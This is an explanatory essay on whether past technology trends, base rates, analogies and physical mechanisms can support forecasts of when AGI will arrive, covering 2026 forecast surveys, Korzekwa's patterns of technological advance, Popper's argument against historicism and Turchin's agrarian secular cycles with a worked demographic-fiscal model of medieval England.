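# Whether Past Technology Trends Can Justify Forecasts of AGI

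## What a forecast of AGI can be based on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Cognitive tasks include drafting a contract, finding the fault in a program and designing an experiment, but not physical work such as laying bricks. Cost matters because a system that matched human work at a hundred times the price would replace almost no workers, even though it would be a scientific feat.

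Other definitions are in wide use, and forecast dates change with the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight definitions. Language models largely drafted this review for the research organisation RAND, and human researchers checked it. One definition requires only that a system do most human jobs as well as a typical worker. A stricter one requires it to match the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effect on society rather than by comparison with people, and requires a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

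If AGI is defined loosely enough, it can be said to exist already. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, and 22.3 per cent answered that it already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The phrasing of a question can also shift the answer by decades. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, and it published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the respondents put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was instead about the year in which machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two dates are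 56 years apart, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, and AI Impacts finds the reason for the gap unclear.

### Arrival, suddenness and effects

Forecasts of AGI concern at least three different things. The most familiar is the date of arrival, which forecasters usually give as a median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist. This date can be ambiguous, because a company may have a system in its laboratory well before anyone else can use it.

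A forecast can also be about how suddenly AGI will arrive. Capabilities might improve steadily until they pass the human level, or they might jump. Writers on technology call a sudden advance a discontinuity when it is worth many years of progress at the previous rate. In lectures that appeared as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, expects capabilities to grow much faster within a year or two, as AI systems take over AI research. Faster growth is not necessarily a discontinuity, and someone who expects AGI to arrive late can still expect the final progress toward it to be quick.

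A forecast can also be based on AI's effects. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests), asked its panel how AI will rank among history's technologies by 2040. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the experts on average gave a 35 per cent chance that AI will rank with electricity, 24 per cent that it will rank with agriculture and 11 per cent that it will rank with the rise of humans. A later round, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered deaths from disease, life expectancy and wealth.

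A technology's economic effects can come long after the technology itself. Sarma and colleagues recount that American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector, though they add that software spreads much faster than motors and wiring. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no great change in employment before 2045 may therefore both be right. Evidence about one of these questions may also be of little use for another. The slow spread of electricity helps us estimate how soon AGI would change the economy, but hardly helps us estimate when somebody will build it.

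### Four kinds of ground

Suppose that a family wants to know when its new kitchen will be ready. It could reason in four ways.

*Trend extrapolation* forecasts a measured quantity by assuming it will keep changing as it has in the past. For example, if fitters have installed two cabinets a day since Monday and twelve remain, extrapolation gives six more working days.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, a set of past cases that one treats as similar enough to the new case to inform a forecast about it. If a firm fitted twenty kitchens last year and finished fifteen late, a family hiring it may put the chance that their kitchen will be late at about three in four.

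An *analogy* applies a conclusion from one or a few past cases to a new case because they share features. For example, the flat upstairs has the same layout and old pipes as this one. Its kitchen renovation took nine weeks because the plumber had to replace the pipes, so this renovation may take nine weeks too.

A *mechanism-based forecast* is based on how a thing works or on physical limits. For example, a fresh floor screed dries at roughly a millimetre a day, so fitters have to wait about 40 days for a 40-millimetre layer to dry, and adding more fitters does not shorten the wait.

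The four bases rely on experience in different ways. Base rates and analogies require experience with other kitchens. Extending the trend requires only the record of this kitchen, but it works only if the remaining cabinets are much like those already in place, and it fails if the last corner has a crooked wall. Such background facts, which must stay fixed for a past pattern to continue, are the *boundary conditions* of the forecast. The drying time does not depend on the kitchen, but builders know it from many earlier floors, so a forecast based on it still relies on experience with parts of the job.

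Forecasters of AGI have used all four. The research nonprofit METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete on their own, by the time a skilled human would need, and others extrapolate the trend. The researcher Tom Davidson derived a probability from the record of other ambitious research goals. Writers who compare AI to electricity or the industrial revolution argue by analogy. Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, based her "biological anchors" on the amount of computation that brains and evolution needed to produce intelligence. In practice, forecasters combine these kinds. Cotra used biology to estimate the computation required, then extrapolated trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency to estimate the year in which somebody could afford it.

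Forecasters often sort their methods into two groups. Those who take an *outside view* treat the case as one of a class and predict from how such cases have usually gone. Those who take an *inside view* reason from the details of the case itself, such as its components, inputs and current rate of progress.

### How far the ground moves the date

The sorting matters because, a few years ago, different methods of forecasting AGI gave dates in different centuries. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, compared five explicit models in a review that includes an October 2022 figure from the forecasting platform Metaculus.

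| Model | What the forecast rests on | View | Chance by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computation in brains and evolution, with trends in computing | Inside | 47% | 2052 |
| Whole brain emulation | Progress in scanning, hardware and neuroscience | Inside | 25% | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | Decades of AI research without success, and rates of success elsewhere | Outside | 11% | After 2100 |
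| Phase transitions | How rarely the economy has shifted to a new mode of growth | Outside | 8% | After 2100 |
| Insights | The pace of major discoveries in AI since 1945 | Outside | 8% | After 3000 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The models forecast slightly different events (the emulation model forecasts the simulation of a human brain rather than AGI), and Epoch AI had to interpolate some of the values. But these differences are too small to explain the gap between 2052 and some time after 2100. The reviewers attribute the gap mainly to the long tails of the outside-view models, which place a large share of the probability on dates centuries away. Those tails represent futures in which AGI needs several breakthroughs that nobody has yet foreseen. The inside-view models give such futures less probability because they extrapolate from inputs that researchers already understand.

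The reviewers also disagreed about which basis for a forecast to trust. One member of Epoch AI's staff gave biological anchors a weight of 0.76 and the semi-informative priors 0.15, while a colleague gave them 0.42 and 0.50. The weighted average of all five models had a median of 2089. None of the individual models had that median, and different weights would have moved it by decades.

Forecasts from personal judgement, without an explicit model, were earlier still, with medians between 2039 and 2060. The reviewers suspected that most of these forecasters were taking an inside view based on recent progress. There is direct evidence of this for Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record. It brought its dates forward between two rounds, apparently in large part because its members had moved from outside-view to inside-view models.

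### The spread of forecasts in 2026

Those figures are now history. Dates have come closer under almost every method since then, but they have not converged.

The forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel is among the later ones. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

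People can easily leave out the condition when they quote the date. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, so an unconditional median would fall later, between 2050 and 2065. This is only approximate, because medians of separate answers do not combine exactly. The panel's definition is also demanding. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks. The definition is more lenient on cost than the one at the head of this section, because it allows the system to cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

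The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, is at the early end of the range. It forecasts dates for a series of milestones on the way to AGI, which it defines as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An early milestone is the "automated coder", when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. By August, their dates had become slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The group also made clear at that point that its forecasts assume development as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it.

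On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their dates again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development by much. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The milestone is narrower than AGI because it covers only research on AI, so 2027 is not the group's date for AGI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given the milestone only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

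A report by METR on the AI company Anthropic changed their minds. METR estimated that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepted the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

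Other forecasts fall between these extremes, most of them closer to the early one. The Metaculus community's median forecast was about 2033 in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020, though Sarma and colleagues note that the platform's criteria are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI. Tom's Guide reports in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, spoke of AGI in five to ten years in December 2025 and now speaks of two or three. His co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent, according to the business outlet Inc. Russia.

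Recent experience counts somewhat against the later dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it the most. Experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, the median expert expected the longest software task that an AI completes with 80 per cent reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. Forecasters who judged the pace of progress well over 18 months could still be wrong about whether it will continue until AGI, which has not yet been tested.

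Forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they use different definitions and conditions. Much of the remaining difference depends on what people accept as evidence about something that has never happened. Sarma and colleagues call AGI unprecedented and conclude that historical analogies are of limited value. A 2022 exchange put the problem more sharply by contrasting AGI with agrarian societies, whose governing conditions stayed much the same for millennia. This raises the question of whether any kind of evidence can support a forecast of AGI without earlier cases of it.

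## The argument that there is no experience to learn from

The 2022 exchange began beneath a blog post about older technologies by Rick Korzekwa (2022). *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* described four regularities he had noticed while studying the history of technology at AI Impacts. He meant advances that gave people an important new capability, such as flight, the telegraph, penicillin and the laser. He left out most record-breaking buildings and ships because people mainly built those when somebody had the means and the desire, without any new method.

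### Korzekwa's four patterns

The first version of a new technology usually has little or no practical value. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic took a whole day to transmit a message as long as a couple of tweets, and it failed completely after three weeks. Korzekwa thinks this happens because inventors neglect everything else to get something to work at all. For example, an engineer who wants to fly a First World War bomber across the ocean will maximise its range and may give up its ability to carry bombs.

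Progress then speeds up. Wind-powered ships took roughly 300 years to double their average speed across the Atlantic. Steamships doubled theirs in about 50 years, and aircraft doubled theirs twice in less than 40. Korzekwa suggests that a crude first version leaves many easy improvements to make. He also gives the counterexample of computer hardware, which has improved smoothly through major changes in the underlying technology.

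Famous advances also tend to follow less famous ones. The laser dates from 1960, but in the early 1940s scientists had already used explosives to produce flashes in argon gas that were brighter than any lamp. Korzekwa admits that this pattern may exist only because technology as a whole was accelerating from about 1700 until about 1950, so almost any invention of that period came after unusually fast progress.

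In the remaining pattern, experts disagree about what will work until somebody makes it work. Few of the researchers racing to build a laser expected the winning design to succeed, and some scientists on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, expected the device to fail entirely. Both groups still agreed on the outline of the problem and mostly knew which questions were unanswered.

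If AI follows these patterns, the first systems with an important new ability will be poor but improve rapidly, and experts will argue about whether the ability is feasible until it is demonstrated. The patterns bear on how suddenly AGI would arrive and how useful its first version would be, but they don't give a date. Disagreement among experts is especially weak evidence about timing, because experts disagree about distant technologies as well as imminent ones. At most, it weakens the argument that AGI must be far away because researchers still argue about how to build it.

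Korzekwa wrote the post to present the patterns, without trying to prove them. He had made no serious statistical check, and he thought AI was unlikely to follow the default they describe. His sample was also biased. Most of the technologies had come to AI Impacts' attention as candidates for discontinuities, and the group had then favoured those with a clear measure of progress. He thought there was a roughly 50 per cent chance that at least one of the four patterns was mostly wrong.

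That estimate is compatible with each pattern being fairly reliable. If the patterns were equally reliable and independent, each would have about an 84 per cent chance of being mostly right, because 0.84 to the fourth power is about 0.5. But all four come from the same sample, and a single fault in it could affect several at once. In that case the chance for each pattern would be between 50 and 84 per cent. Korzekwa considers the two patterns about faster progress, before and after an advance, less robust than the others.

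### The commenter's objection

Korzekwa also posted the text on a discussion forum, where one reader suspected that the choice of technologies had determined the result. The reader argued that computers, guns and mobile phones all developed without a sudden jump, and that AI might do the same. Korzekwa thought this was basically right, and he conceded that there might never be a clear "first version" of an AI that transforms the world. If there isn't one, a pattern about first versions would not apply to such an AI.

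Another commenter rejected the whole exercise, arguing that nobody has experience of developing AGI and that the same is true of every new technology. Past experience would be a better guide in an agrarian society, the commenter said, because its boundary conditions are stable. Predictions of new technology from history rely on shaky analogies, and a forecaster with enough freedom to choose among them can reach any conclusion. For example, a forecaster can cite the Wright brothers to argue that experts are too cautious, or the absence of flying cars to argue that enthusiasts are too hopeful.

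The commenter advised forecasters to ignore the Wright brothers, the Manhattan Project and Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and to study physics instead. The relevant facts would be how air flows around a wing, the masses of atoms, and the minimum energy a computer must use to erase a bit of information. In the commenter's view, even an incomplete understanding of the physics is more informative than a vague resemblance to the past.

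This objection combines three claims, and a person can accept any one of them without the others:

- There is no earlier case of AGI.
- People can choose the technology, the period and the measure of progress that suit their argument.
- The statement that progress was smooth along some measure can never turn out to be false.

### The missing precedent

Past technology trends can be informative even though nobody has built AGI. The history of lamps, for example, was useful before anyone built the first laser in 1960. Someone who knew that history would have known how bright existing light sources were, how fast they were improving, and how large an advance a new source would have to be to stand out. They could not have used it to predict when the laser would arrive.

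The evidence that the commenter preferred also comes from past experience, since physicists know the masses of atoms from measuring them. Such measurements are more dependable than analogies because a uranium atom behaves today as it did in 1900, while inventors, budgets and institutions change. The dispute is therefore about whether the circumstances behind a past pattern also hold for AGI, and a forecaster who uses the history of technology has to give some reason to think they do. That is hard, but easier than having to point to an earlier AGI. One participant in the discussion agreed that AGI might depart drastically from past experience, but still found it a wild claim that history offers no lessons about it.

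### Choosing the measure of progress

The atomic bomb is the commenter's best case of cherry-picking. Early nuclear bombs were comparable to conventional ones in explosive yield per dollar, so a graph of that quantity shows no great jump. In energy density, which is the energy released per kilogram, nuclear material surpasses chemical explosives about a million times. Korzekwa reports that the energy density of conventional explosives rose by only 20 per cent in the hundred years before 1945. At that rate a million-fold gain would have taken about 7,600 years. (A complete bomb gained less than this, because nuclear material makes up only a small part of its weight.)

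Both graphs can be accurate, and the choice between them need not be arbitrary because it depends on the question. Yield per dollar matters to a government that wants to know whether it can afford more destruction than before, while energy per kilogram matters for working out what a single aircraft could do to a city.

The commenter's deeper complaint, however, was that people recognise the right measure only in hindsight. Someone plotting the slow improvement of explosives before the war would have had no reason to expect a million-fold jump. The reason to expect one came from the difference in mass between uranium and the atoms it splits into, because that difference shows how much energy fission can release.

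This is a good argument for looking at physics, but some physicists drew the wrong conclusion from it. In *The problem of future knowledge*, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2012) recalls how Robert Millikan, a Nobel laureate in physics, responded to the chemist Frederick Soddy's speculation about atomic bombs. Millikan replied that new evidence made it highly improbable that there was any appreciable subatomic energy to tap.

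The commenter also used the telegraph to show how easily anyone can change the measure in the middle of a debate, claiming that the first transatlantic cable cut the delay in communication more than ten-million-fold as soon as it was switched on. That figure depends on what one times. If a steamship took ten days to carry a letter across, a ten-million-fold cut would reduce the delay to less than a tenth of a second, which could at most be the delay of a single electrical pulse. Korzekwa's figure for a short message on the same cable is a whole day, so for somebody with a message to send, the gain was about ten-fold, and it lasted three weeks. The gap between these results supports the commenter's point about measures, but it weakens the claim that the cable was an enormous discontinuity.

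Korzekwa used the laser to respond to the example of the bomb. He argued that the laser's physical advantage over other light sources, in intensity and coherence (how far its waves stay in step), was at least as large as that of nuclear weapons over conventional explosives. Yet the first laser did not produce a spot bright enough to photograph for publication. The Hiroshima bomb was about as simple a device, and inefficient, but it far surpassed every conventional bomb. Korzekwa attributed the difference to the cost of an attempt. The bomb used something like a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which gave its designers a strong reason to make the first one useful, while people working on lasers could build a poor one cheaply and improve it later.

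The commenter accepted these facts but asked what was so important about the first laser, since the starting point of a technology is also open to choice. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was practical only for pumping water out of coal mines, and steam engines took decades more to become good enough for locomotives. The steam engine's slow early period lasted decades if its history begins with Newcomen, but well over a thousand years if it begins with the steam-powered contraptions of antiquity.

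Researchers can guard against cherry-picking by choosing the technologies, starting points and measures before they look at the results. A systematic count of discontinuities is meant to do this, but Korzekwa's post was not such a study. The charge of cherry-picking is therefore a serious objection to his examples, and to any argument based on the Wright brothers alone, but it does not show that every use of history is arbitrary.

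### Whether "smooth" can ever be false

The commenter's last objection was that a claim of smooth progress explains nothing, because it fits any outcome. If AI improves gradually as companies use more computing power, progress is smooth. In a hard takeoff, an AI improves itself from a modest level to far beyond human ability in a few days, but it would still pass through a series of versions, each only a little better than the one before. The commenter joked that if humanity survived, some future blogger would plot those versions on a graph and announce that AI had developed like every other technology.

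The philosopher Karl Popper made the same complaint about psychoanalysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that no conceivable human behaviour could contradict psychoanalytic theories. He considered this apparent strength a critical weakness, because it meant the theories could not genuinely predict anything. For Popper, a scientific theory has to be incompatible with some possible observations.

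The claim that progress is always smooth along some measure fails that test, but a more specific claim can pass it. In the commenter's example, progress is smooth from one version to the next, but whether an advance is a discontinuity depends on calendar time. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the share of human work AI can do will rise smoothly over calendar time. If the share then rises from a third to nearly all within a week, the prediction is false, however many versions the AI went through in that week.

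Korzekwa's patterns had more content than the commenter's version, and his post had already identified the bomb as an exception. He replied that he was describing what usually happens, not laws or hard rules, and that one can see why it did not happen with nuclear weapons. He added that nuclear weapons still belong in the comparison and that the way they developed should make people more worried about AGI.

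Claims about tendencies are risky because people can find a special reason for every exception. Korzekwa expected to respond to new information mainly by narrowing the class of advances to which his patterns apply. Popper objected to the same habit in Marxists, who he thought rescued their theory from failed predictions by adding assumptions to it.

Korzekwa's explanation of the bomb is testable, however. If costly materials push designers to make a first version useful, then other technologies with very expensive prototypes should have started out useful more often than those with cheap prototypes. The explanation also changes what one should expect of AI. The pattern, to which the bomb is the best-known exception, suggests that the first AGI would be feeble, but Korzekwa wrote that a multi-billion-dollar effort, by a state for example, might produce a first version advanced enough to be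 a major global risk.

### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

The commenter thought that physics could guide a forecast, but Popper made a more general argument that seems to undermine forecasts of any new technology. He directed it at "historicism", his name for the view that we can predict the course of human development from the patterns, laws or trends of history. His main example was Marxism.

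McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the argument in five steps, following Popper's own summary:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
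5. Therefore the basic aim of historicism is misguided.

McDonough illustrates the inference with Thomas Malthus, who extrapolated population growth against a finite supply of resources and concluded that mass starvation would become inevitable. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food, managing land and limiting population growth. The same problem applies more directly to extrapolations of progress towards AGI, because inventing AGI would itself be a growth of knowledge.

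Popper defended the second step by arguing that if people could predict tomorrow's knowledge, they would already have it today. He also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor can predict its own future results, and concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge. Others have made a similar claim about new goods and services, as in Scientific American's *The Limits of Scientific Prediction*.

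Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system is isolated, stationary and recurrent, and that modern society is none of these things. In other fields, scientists mostly make conditional predictions, such as "if X happens, Y will happen". Popper did not dispute that trends exist or that it is useful to observe them. But a trend can change when the conditions that sustain it change, so a forecaster who relies on it has to know what those conditions are.

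This still allows a good deal of forecasting. Popper accepted that economists can predict that certain developments will occur under certain conditions, and many forecasts of AGI, including those of the AI Futures Project, already have that form. But predicting when AGI will actually arrive also requires estimating how likely those conditions are to hold.

### Whether a forecaster must know how

*Popper and the Course of History*, an article in Mises Wire, which is published by a free-market institute, makes the most direct criticism of Popper's second step. Popper defined future knowledge as knowledge that people will have but nobody has now. The definition implies that nobody has this knowledge now, but not that any such knowledge will exist. The article compares Popper to a professor who warns his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to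 a question they do not know the answer to. The professor's statement is true, but the class learns nothing about the exam from it.

The article grants that future discoveries will probably surprise us, because past discoveries often did. But that is an inference from history, so someone who rejects all lessons from the history of technology cannot use it to show that new technologies are unpredictable.

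Rescher defends a narrower version of Popper's position. He argues that people can predict that someone will make a certain discovery but not what the discovery will consist of, because anyone who could predict it in detail could make it now. Sometimes people also lack the concepts needed to understand the discovery. Ancient scientists, for example, did not know the half-life of californium and could not have understood it if someone had told them.

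AGI can be described before anyone knows how to build it, because its definition specifies what a system must be able to do and leaves open how the system does it. A person can therefore understand the claim that somebody will build AGI by 2050 without any idea of the design. The Mises Wire article notes that some people at the beginning of the twentieth century similarly predicted television without understanding how to make a television set.

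Space flight is an intermediate case, because people understood the principle before they could build the rockets. According to Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), engineers in the early twentieth century lacked the metalworking techniques and expertise to build large aerospace vehicles, but they understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of large aluminium structures. Those who studied the matter were confident that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit. Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, calls this method "exploratory engineering". In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he credits the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky with using it to show that rockets could take people beyond the Earth.

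So Popper's argument does not rule out every forecast of a new technology, and a forecaster does not always need to know how to build it. But showing that orbital flight was possible, as the rocket engineers did, is not the same as predicting when it would happen. The people who foresaw television are also easy to remember because they were right, and a fair test would have to include failed forecasts, such as those of flying cars.

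Forecasts of AGI's date usually spread probability over many years, which is a weaker kind of prediction than the one Popper attacked. Rescher illustrates the trade-off between precision and confidence with the height of a tree. Someone who estimates it at 25 feet can be quite sure that the estimate is within five feet of the true height, and virtually certain that it is within ten. Similarly, a forecaster can be more confident about a range of decades than about a single year, although a wide enough range is of little use.

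Philosophers of social science also use "prediction" in a modest sense. Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, rejects three arguments that social phenomena are unpredictable in principle. By prediction he means a rough forecast of how a social system will develop, with a certain probability. One of his examples is a model of a neighbourhood in which residents move if too many of their neighbours belong to the other group. Nobody can deduce the resulting pattern of segregation directly from the residents' preferences, but a researcher can forecast it by running the model on a computer faster than real people move house. To do this, the researcher must know the rules by which people act. Invention is harder to forecast because a new idea can change what people are able to do, and a researcher cannot include that idea in a simulation before anyone has thought of it.

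If a forecast can only be probable, there must be some way to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. Alexander Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, insists that additions to scientific knowledge must withstand tests of predictive success. He admits that philosophers have not stated this requirement precisely. They have not settled which descriptions of past cases one may project onto future ones, or whether fitting past events counts as much as predicting new ones. Rosenberg regards these problems as technicalities that need not stop anyone from accepting the requirement.

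Both problems affect Korzekwa's patterns. The dispute over yield per dollar and energy density was about which description of the past to project forward, and Korzekwa found all four patterns by looking back. By Rosenberg's standard, they would count as knowledge only if they also held for technologies Korzekwa had not yet examined. The standard is just as demanding for Popper's side, because anyone who accepts it and also believes that nobody can predict innovation must conclude that scientific knowledge of when new technologies will arrive is impossible.

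The part of Popper's argument that still holds is that it is hard to predict when discoveries will be made. Rescher points out that geologists can estimate how much gold or oil remains to be found because they know the extent of the Earth, but nobody can estimate in this way how much knowledge remains to be discovered. If AGI requires only more computing power and steady improvement of existing methods, a forecaster can measure the pace of both and has little need to foresee discoveries. If it requires ideas nobody has had yet, its date depends on an unknown number of discoveries, each of which could take a year or a century. Whether AGI requires such ideas depends on how AI systems work and what they still lack, so the question cannot be settled by logic alone.

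## Agrarian cycles and the conditions under which history repeats

The commenter who rejected lessons from the history of technology made an exception for *secular cycles*, in which an agrarian society's population, elites and state power rise and fall over two to three centuries. If conditions were as stable as the commenter thought, each cycle repeated the same process, so earlier cycles could be evidence about later ones. Forecasts of AGI have no earlier cases of AGI to draw on.

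This contrast relies on the claims that agrarian history repeated itself and that it did so under fixed conditions. Both are partly true, but the evidence for them is weaker than the commenter assumed.

### How a cycle runs

*Secular Cycles* (Turchin and Nefedov, 2009) starts from Malthus's argument about population and land. As Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) explains it, any group living above subsistence keeps reproducing until it is back at subsistence.

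That argument alone does not explain a cycle, because population could rise to the limit of what the land can feed and stay there. Turchin (2009), in *Long-Term Population Cycles in Human Societies*, uses two examples from ecology to show that a cycle also requires a delayed response. Among territorial mammals, an animal without a territory does not breed, so growth stops as soon as the territories are full. Predators respond more slowly, because they need time to multiply when prey become plentiful. Once predators are numerous, they keep reducing the number of prey even when few prey are left. Because of this delay, both populations overshoot and then oscillate.

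In an agrarian society, the delay comes from the elites and the state. Jack Goldstone developed this idea in a 1991 book on revolutions in the early modern world, and Turchin and Nefedov built on it. Alexander (2016) summarises the sequence in *Application of Mathematical Models to English Secular Cycles*. When there are more workers than the farmland needs, wages fall and rents rise. Shrewd landowners make large profits and more families join the elite, while landowners who let their land on long leases become poorer. The growing elite competes for wealth and position. Once the land can support no more people, output per head declines, the competition turns into civil conflict, the state collapses and the population falls. Conflict then recurs until the elite has shrunk.

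Turchin and Nefedov call the four phases of this process expansion, stagflation, crisis and depression. During stagflation the population still grows, but more slowly, and ordinary people get poorer.

Turchin also used population models to estimate how long such a cycle should last, independently of the historical record. In standard models, cycles with this kind of delay usually take 6 to 15 generations. With human generations of 20 to 30 years, that gives 120 to 450 years, with 200 to 300 the most likely. As a check, he used the formula for the period of a simple predator-prey cycle, T = 2π/√(rd), where r is the growth rate of the prey and d is the rate at which predators die off without prey. If r and d are both about 2 to 3 per cent a year, the period is between 209 and 314 years. Turchin calls this check very crude, and he does not claim that humans have a predator. Still, the expected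 length of a cycle has some basis in how populations grow, as well as in the historical record.

### The model in equations

In his book *Historical Dynamics* (2003), Turchin gave a simple mathematical version of the theory called the demographic-fiscal model. It leaves out the elites and links only the population and the state. In Alexander's notation it has three equations:

- dN/dt = rN(1 − N/Nmax)
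- Nmax = K + CS/(κ + S)
- dS/dt = γ(1 − N/Nmax)N − βN

N is the population and dN/dt is its change per year. Nmax is the number of people the land can support, and r is the population's growth rate when land is plentiful. In the first equation, growth slows as N approaches Nmax and becomes negative if N exceeds it.

S is the state's accumulated resources, measured in years of labour. K is the number of people the land can support without a state, when farmers have to stay close to strongholds for safety. A state that keeps order makes more land safe to farm, enough to support up to C more people. The constant κ is the level of S at which the land can support C/2 more people.

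The third equation is the state's budget. The expression (1 − N/Nmax) represents the surplus each person produces, which falls to zero as the land fills up. The state collects a share γ of the surplus and spends β per person.

Alexander simplified the model so that the state either functions or does not. The land supports K + C people while S is above zero and only K when S reaches zero. He set γ to 1 and fitted the other values to estimates of England's population. For the Middle Ages he obtained r = 0.013, K = 1.65 million, K + C = 5.4 million and β = 0.31.

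Suppose that a cycle starts with these values and 1.5 million people in 1070. The population is at 28 per cent of capacity, so the surplus is 0.72 per head. The state spends only 0.31 per head and saves the rest, while the population grows by 0.9 per cent a year. The surplus shrinks to 0.31 when the population reaches 69 per cent of capacity, or 3.7 million, which happens in about 1205. After that the state spends more than it collects, although the population is still growing. Its reserves run out in about 1315, when there are 4.9 million people. Capacity then drops to 1.65 million, and the population begins to shrink by about 2.6 per cent a year. (Alexander's own results are similar, with a peak in S around 1200 and a peak in population in 1315.)

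This version of the model describes how a state runs out of resources but not how a new one recovers, so it cannot start the next cycle. The state can save again only if the population is below 69 per cent of the new, lower capacity, but the population falls towards that capacity from above and never gets below it. Alexander therefore restarted the model in 1485 and 1690, dates he chose from historical evidence.

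The meaning of S is also uncertain. Its medieval peak converts to about £0.6 million, and Alexander doubts the English state of the time could have raised that much. He suggests S might instead represent the state's legitimacy, which is much harder to measure than money.

### Plantagenet England

Turchin and Nefedov's chapter *Medieval England* covers a cycle from about 1150 to 1485. The cycle begins after the civil war of King Stephen's reign and ends with the Wars of the Roses, a long struggle for the crown between branches of the royal family.

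| | Early figure | Around 1300 | Late figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | About 2 million (1086) | 4.5–6 million | 2–2.5 million (about 1450) |
| Price of 100 kg of wheat, in grams of silver | 11 (about 1150) | 44 | 20–25 (after 1350) |
| Great noble families | 160 (1200) | About 200 | About 60 (1500) |
| Knights and esquires | About 1,000 (1200) | 3,000 | 1,300 (1500) |
| Lesser gentry | About 5,000 (12th century) | About 15,000 | 5,000 (1500) |

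By 1300 a typical peasant family could barely feed itself. Turchin and Nefedov estimate the budget of a family that held 15 acres and planted 10 of them each year. It harvested 10 quarters of wheat (a quarter was about 218 kilograms) and kept 2.5 for seed. Rent, the church tithe, taxes and other dues took 4.3 quarters, which left 3.2. The family needed at least 4 to live on, so it had to find income elsewhere. The average income of the great nobles had more than doubled in real terms over the previous century.

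The harvests of 1315 and 1316 were disastrous. On five manors in southern England, tenant deaths rose from 47 a year in the late thirteenth century to 106 a year in the 1310s. The Black Death arrived in 1348 and killed 30 to 40 per cent of the population in its first outbreak. By the late 1370s, after three more outbreaks, England's population was less than half what it had been in 1300.

The first outbreak of plague killed a smaller share of the elite, about 27 per cent of middle-ranking landowners and 8 per cent of peers, compared with probably more than 40 per cent of peasants. This left more lords for each peasant and made labour scarce. Landowners tried to hold wages down by law, but each had a reason to offer slightly more than his neighbours, so the limits failed. For a time the Hundred Years War also gave the elite income from pay, plunder and ransoms.

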